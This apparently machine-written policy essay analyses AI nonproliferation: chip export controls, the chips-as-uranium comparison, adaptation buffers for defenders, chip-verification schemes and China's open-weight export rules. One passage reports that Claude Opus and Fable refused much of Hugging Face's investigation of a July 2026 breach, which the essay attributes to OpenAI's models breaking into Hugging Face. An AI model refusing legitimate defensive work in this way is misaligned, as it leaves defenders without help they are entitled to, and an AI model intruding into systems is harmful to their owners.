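Visa restrictions have the same problem. Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernization. The ban keeps some people from learning sensitive skills, but it also pushes some talented researchers to work elsewhere. The best-known cautionary case is that of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. The US government accused him of communist sympathies, held him under partial house arrest for five years and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he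 went on to lead the country's missile program.

The United States has done better at keeping know-how from China by attracting researchers. Most of the Chinese researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked have stayed in the United States, which benefits from their work, and they are unavailable to Chinese developers.

Another kind of restriction stops a country's own people from helping a rival. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. American equipment makers immediately withdrew their service engineers, but foreign competitors had to withdraw only employees with American passports. The rule quickly stopped the people it covered from helping, but it was much less effective at slowing Chinese chip factories.

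China also tries to keep its experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. Other reports said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These travel limits make it harder for American companies to recruit these people, but DeepSeek has published many of its methods. The limits may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home, since they might not be able to leave again.

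### Chips as fissile material

The best-known strategy for AI nonproliferation borrows from nuclear nonproliferation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to the fissile material, such as uranium, that every nuclear weapon needs. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

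*Superintelligence Strategy* calls on governments to know where every high-end chip is, protect model weights like other sensitive secrets, and encourage companies to detect malicious users. These measures are for "rogue actors," meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper predicts that the great powers will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them dominance over the rest.

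Much of the comparison between advanced chips and highly enriched uranium holds. Like uranium, chips are physical objects that few countries can make, and the factories are enormous and hard to hide. Chips are even easier to control in some ways, because they can carry software that reports their location. They also become outdated within a few years, while enriched uranium lasts practically forever, so a state that can't buy new chips gradually loses the value of its old ones.

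But the amount of material needed for a bomb is fairly stable. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a figure of about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which a state could make one. If that amount fell to a third each year, as the computing needed to train a model of a given quality has done, it would be less than a kilogram after three years, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller quantities.

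An even bigger difference is that models can be copied. A country needs more uranium for each bomb it builds, but a developer can train a model once and give it to the whole world. One copy of Kimi K3 runs on 16 H200s. Nvidia will probably sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so to stop someone from running even one copy, inspectors would have to notice 16 missing chips, or about one in every 370,000 sold that year. Someone could also rent the chips instead.

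This makes the comparison weakest for the actors Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. A terrorist group or a small pariah state has little reason to train a frontier model when it can download one. Chip controls do far more against large rivals that want to train their own models and run them for hundreds of millions of people, but Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence for them. Their proposals to protect weights and screen users work better against small actors, but these too fail once a sufficiently dangerous model is free to download.

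Nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he worried that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Control of uranium can't explain all of this, because American protection and the nonproliferation treaty also kept many states from building a bomb.

### Whether denial backfires

Opponents of denial argue that it pushes other countries to build their own technology, so the supplier loses both sales and influence. In the 1990s the United States generally allowed companies to export encryption only if it used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher broke one by trial and error in eight days, mostly on ordinary workstations. Foreign customers had good reason to want stronger encryption, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had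 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

The weak encryption also remained in software after the policy ended. In 2015, security researchers found that attackers could trick many modern browsers and websites into using the old export versions.

Encryption is a weaker precedent for chips than for open-weight models. A foreign programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper, but nobody can make an advanced chip that way.

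Europe's Galileo satellites are a better comparison for chips because they took a rich group of countries many years and around €10 billion to build. The United States offered its navigation system, GPS, to the world for free but deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Although it never cut Europe off, European governments didn't want to depend on a system the American military controlled, and in 2002 they approved Galileo over American objections. Galileo's first services began in 2016.

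The possibility of being cut off from GPS was enough to justify Galileo, so the actual AI cutoff in June 2026 gave governments a much stronger reason to want their own AI. But Galileo took 14 years to go from approval to its first services, and GPS kept improving in the meantime.

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) adds the example of commercial satellites, where American export controls may have helped foreign competitors grow. Something similar could happen with AI. After the United States restricted its chip purchases, Saudi Arabia expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Huawei has gained customers, including DeepSeek, that might otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia.

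It is hard to know how much of this the controls caused. China created a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls began, and would have kept supporting Huawei anyway. The controls probably sped this up by forcing Chinese developers to help make Huawei's chips usable. Rhodium Group says American policymakers had already assumed that China would become more self-reliant and accepted this as a downside. They hoped Chinese companies would still struggle to supply even their home market.

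Supporters of the controls reply that a temporary lead can be worth the lost sales and influence. Suppose China would develop competitive chips in 2040 if it could keep buying American ones, but in 2034 if it couldn't. Controls that began in 2026 would keep China short of chips for eight years, but the United States would then lose six years of sales and influence. The controls would have helped when it mattered most if the most dangerous AI capabilities appeared in 2029, but the United States would have given up its influence too early if they appeared in 2036.

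Different expectations about how soon very powerful AI will arrive explain much of the disagreement over export policy. According to Winter-Levy, people who favor strict control often expect it within a few years, while those who favor selling widely tend to expect slower progress. The two groups could agree about how quickly Huawei will catch up and still disagree about whether to sell China chips.

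The same reasoning gives less support for cutting off access to finished models. Followers usually catch up with a particular model within a year, so a cutoff delays them less than a chip embargo might, but customers who lose access once may look for a permanent replacement.

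## Delay, defense and agreement where denial is incomplete

If followers catch up with most new models within a year, denial mainly delays them, and governments have to decide how to use the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer." Only the leading developers have a dangerous capability during this period, so everyone else can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare.

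Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that terrorists could misuse AI catastrophically, but thinks nonproliferation can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner is more favorable to chip controls that limit how many developers can train frontier models. Sastry and colleagues, who see compute as the best thing to control, also say that better algorithms and hardware limit what such controls can achieve.

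In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues recommend measures that reduce the harm from a capability after it has spread. They argue that denial becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. Heim co-wrote the paper, so some people who stress the importance of compute also support this approach.

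Against cyber attacks, Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids and other critical systems improve their security, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological weapons, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as illustrations. But several of them work whatever model the attacker used. For example, a company can refuse to synthesize smallpox DNA without knowing where the customer got the instructions.

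### How long defenders are exposed

Suppose followers reach a new capability L months after its public release, and defenders need P months to protect their systems against it. If defenders start on release day, they are exposed for P − L months, or not at all if P is smaller than L. Starting H months before the release reduces their exposure to P − L − H months.

With a lag of six months, within the range that AISI measured for cyber attack, and ten months of defensive work, the results are:

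| What happens | L | P | H | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders start on the day of the release | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Defenders wait until followers have the capability | 6 | 10 | −6 | 10 |
| Controls delay followers by three months | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Defenders get the model two months early | 6 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Defenders get it early and it does some of the repairs | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

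Waiting for the first attacks sets defenders back more than any of the other measures helps them. Toner also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, so that defenders can start preparing before a model with those capabilities exists.

Early access can help defenders by giving them a head start and by letting them use the model to find and fix flaws faster. But a developer usually creates the head start by postponing the public release, which delays followers who need the released model for distillation and attackers who would have rented it. Postponement gives defenders no extra time against a follower that develops the capability independently, because that follower's progress doesn't depend on the release.

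L is zero for an attacker with an account, and only the developer's safeguards and account bans can stop them. The group that rented access to Claude for its 2025 espionage campaign didn't have to wait for an open model to match it.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face got useful information from a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. An early-access program therefore has to relax the safeguards for defenders, which requires a reliable way to identify them.

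P, the time a defender needs to update or replace its systems, also varies widely. If the lag L is six months, a browser maker that can update its users within a month is never exposed. A hospital that needs a year is exposed for six months, and a power company that replaces its equipment over three years is exposed for 30 months. Doubling the lag to 12 months would protect the hospital, but the power company would still be exposed for two years. The power company probably needs a way to disconnect its old equipment from the internet more than it needs a longer delay.

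### When integration is the limit

A follower that needs another I months to integrate a model becomes dangerous only after L + I months. Integration may take a small hacking team a few weeks, but an army that has to change its training and command might need three years. If L is six months, the army's opponents would have three and a half years to prepare.

A government that sees integration as the main limit has less to gain from denying rivals models and more from adopting them well itself, because no supplier can withhold integration. It can also watch for signs of a rival's progress, such as large exercises or new training courses, and develop countermeasures, as most navies did against the aircraft carrier.

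Defending a country against hackers is also an integration problem, because thousands of hospitals, water companies and local governments have to change how they maintain their computers, while an attack takes one competent team. Horowitz's theory would therefore predict that the ability to attack spreads faster than the ability to defend. A few well-staffed security centers could lower the organizational requirement by protecting many small organizations, so that each hospital doesn't need its own experts.

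### What inspectors could verify

Suppliers could also agree on common limits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two arrangements modeled on the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would check that governments regulate their frontier developers, and a Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import advanced chips only if it passed this check.

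| | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear model | International Atomic Energy Agency | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| What it would verify | Developers report large training runs, protect their weights and test their models | Advanced chips are where their owners say they are |
| How | Shared tests, monitoring and data center inspections | A registry with an ID for each chip, ownership records, random audits and later features built into the chips |
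| What it could easily miss | Small training runs and copies of weights | A few missing chips |

Belfield describes one way to look for secret training runs without reading anyone's data. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether each chip is in use. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run.

Random audits are better at finding large violations than small ones. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the country has moved only 16, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3, the chance drops to about 5 percent. An agreement like this could make it hard to hide a frontier training run, but it would do little to detect a hacking team using a downloaded model.

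The chip industry suits such an agreement in one respect, which is that it has few manufacturers. Belfield notes that each dual-use good covered by the main nuclear export group has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But access to chips is the main reason to join, and it would attract Britain or India more than China. The United States already refuses to sell China its best chips and would have to relax its controls to offer China anything. The offer will also be worth less as Huawei's production grows.

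Belfield assumes that frontier models will continue to need enormous amounts of compute. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, questions this, pointing to smaller models, training spread over many sites, and open weights. Inspectors looking for huge data centers would also miss later training runs that used less compute to match today's best models, though they could still monitor whatever the frontier was by then.

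An agreement can be worth having even if some members cheat. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a large scale. Only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists couldn't admit to working on them. This probably made the weapons less important, though the secrecy makes it hard to know how many programs there were.

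### Why one open release is enough

A chip supplier that breaks an agreement can sell only what it can make, and Huawei can't even meet demand in China. But a single developer that publishes its model weights can supply the whole world, so the lag for states that rely on downloads depends on the least restrained developer.

A dangerous model is less likely to stay private as more developers have one. If ten developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping it private for a year, the chance that all ten do so is 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). That chance could be much higher if they all follow the same rule, and an agreement would aim to get them to do so.

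American companies that support open weights accept part of this argument. Nvidia's 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, acknowledges that developers can't control weights once they are released. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese models. Safer models might prevent a lot of careless misuse, but a determined attacker would download a different one.

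In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so for now a limit on open release depends mainly on Beijing.

### China's debate over open weights

The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials didn't consider the release of K3 or earlier models an unacceptable risk. In July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and then called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Many people took the speech as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how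 to balance the two goals.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain why Beijing has tolerated open release. Open release brings free engineering help from abroad and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to models whose weights they have. Chinese banks, ministries and military units can run the models offline, where no supplier can cut them off. Open models also give China influence in poorer countries. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that other countries using open models pay for their own computing, which China couldn't afford to provide.

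An engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because most people lack the compute to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. The United States has the compute, but it also has better models. This argument is reasonable for rival states, but not for a small hacking team, which needs only 16 chips. Webster agrees with Woodward and Rogoyski that cyber attacks on Chinese interests could change Beijing's mind, but is more skeptical that dissidents' use of AI would do so, since the state already monitors the internet closely.

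Chinese legal scholars have proposed several compromises. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork before publishing it;
- frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls;
- core national security technology would in principle stay closed.

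The scholar Huang Li wants the government to ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the vulnerability criterion would cover every good programming model, including K3.1 Pro, even though Moonshot removed hacking data from its training.

By the summer, the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, possibly including a ban on public release. CNAS warns that officials have no reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities. If officials wrongly approve a model, anyone can download it before the mistake is discovered.

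On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. It would also prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

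The draft is much gentler on open release than this might suggest. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quote a ministry spokesperson on how the rules would work:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already published | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic license, with almost immediate approval |
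| Installing a restricted model on computers abroad | License required, automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own foreign cloud |
| Foreign customers' use of a restricted model through an app or online service | Outside the controls |

These rules would let most open releases continue but would give the ministry a licensing system it could later tighten. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can shut off the flow of models but isn't doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from October, describes a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. "Potential" seems right, because the draft makes it easy to publish. The public consultation closed on November 15.

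Companies may close their models even without a treaty. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models private, and Alibaba publishes most Qwen models but has held back some of the best. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts a mix of open and closed models, partly because some developers can't afford to give away models that cost so much to train. If the strongest models stayed closed, defenders everywhere would gain time.

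### Promising access to allies

A government might not try to build a frontier model if it could count on using someone else's, much as American protection gave many states less reason to build nuclear weapons. Guaranteed access to American models would also keep allies from putting money and researchers into new projects that might leak or publish their weights.

The June 2026 cutoff made such a promise much less credible. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available without borders. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its model as free from export-control risk. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the cutoff, so these announcements are better evidence of what suppliers thought would sell than of new projects. IAPP quotes a Politico report that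 executives thought the cutoff could undercut the US government's program to sell American AI abroad.

Allies had doubts before June, too. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries in the framework's middle tier would gradually move away from American suppliers and use open models to get around the controls.

A convincing guarantee would have to limit what Washington can do on short notice. A treaty could exempt named allies from future cutoffs or require several months' warning. A stronger guarantee would keep a copy of the weights in an allied data center, so the ally could continue running the model if relations broke down. But every additional copy gives spies another place to steal the weights from, and the United States might reasonably refuse to share its best models on those terms.

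Chinese open models are an alternative, but they can also create dependence. Lawfare compares them to the cheap telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied to developing countries two decades ago. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. A downloaded model is easier to replace than a phone network, but a country may also come to rely on the chips, cloud services and updates that go with the model. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* recommends that Europe build up its defenses against foreign models while using public purchasing to support European open-weight developers.

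Guaranteeing allies access to a capability would mainly keep down the number of independent developers. The capability would still spread, since the allies could use it. The guarantee would also do nothing about hostile states, because nobody would offer it to them.

### Why these strategies may fail

Poor countries would probably benefit least from a delay. Many of their hospitals and ministries use software that no longer gets security updates, and they have few specialists to replace it. Developers that give defenders early access are likely to start with large companies they already know. If rich countries become hard to attack, criminals may also turn to poorer ones.

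Even a well-prepared defender can fall behind if new threats arrive too quickly. Suppose a new capability appears every six months, followers obtain each one six months later, and a single team of defenders needs ten months to deal with each in turn. The team finishes its work on the first capability four months after followers get it, on the second eight months after, and on the third twelve months after. Toner accepts that adaptation may not be enough if AI advances very fast.

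The buffer can also disappear without warning. Someone might find a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Attackers could then use it at once, without any period in which only the leading developers had the capability.

Some dangers have no good defense. Vaccines for a new disease come too late for the people who catch it first. A state that falls behind in a race to automate AI research has no vulnerability to patch and can only try to catch up, negotiate or threaten. Toner's argument doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control, and Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt to that.

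Agreements may come too late as well. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, five states had already tested nuclear weapons. Belfield expects the AI institutions to take years or even decades to build. Any dangerous model that developers publish before then will remain available, so inspectors could help contain only later capabilities.
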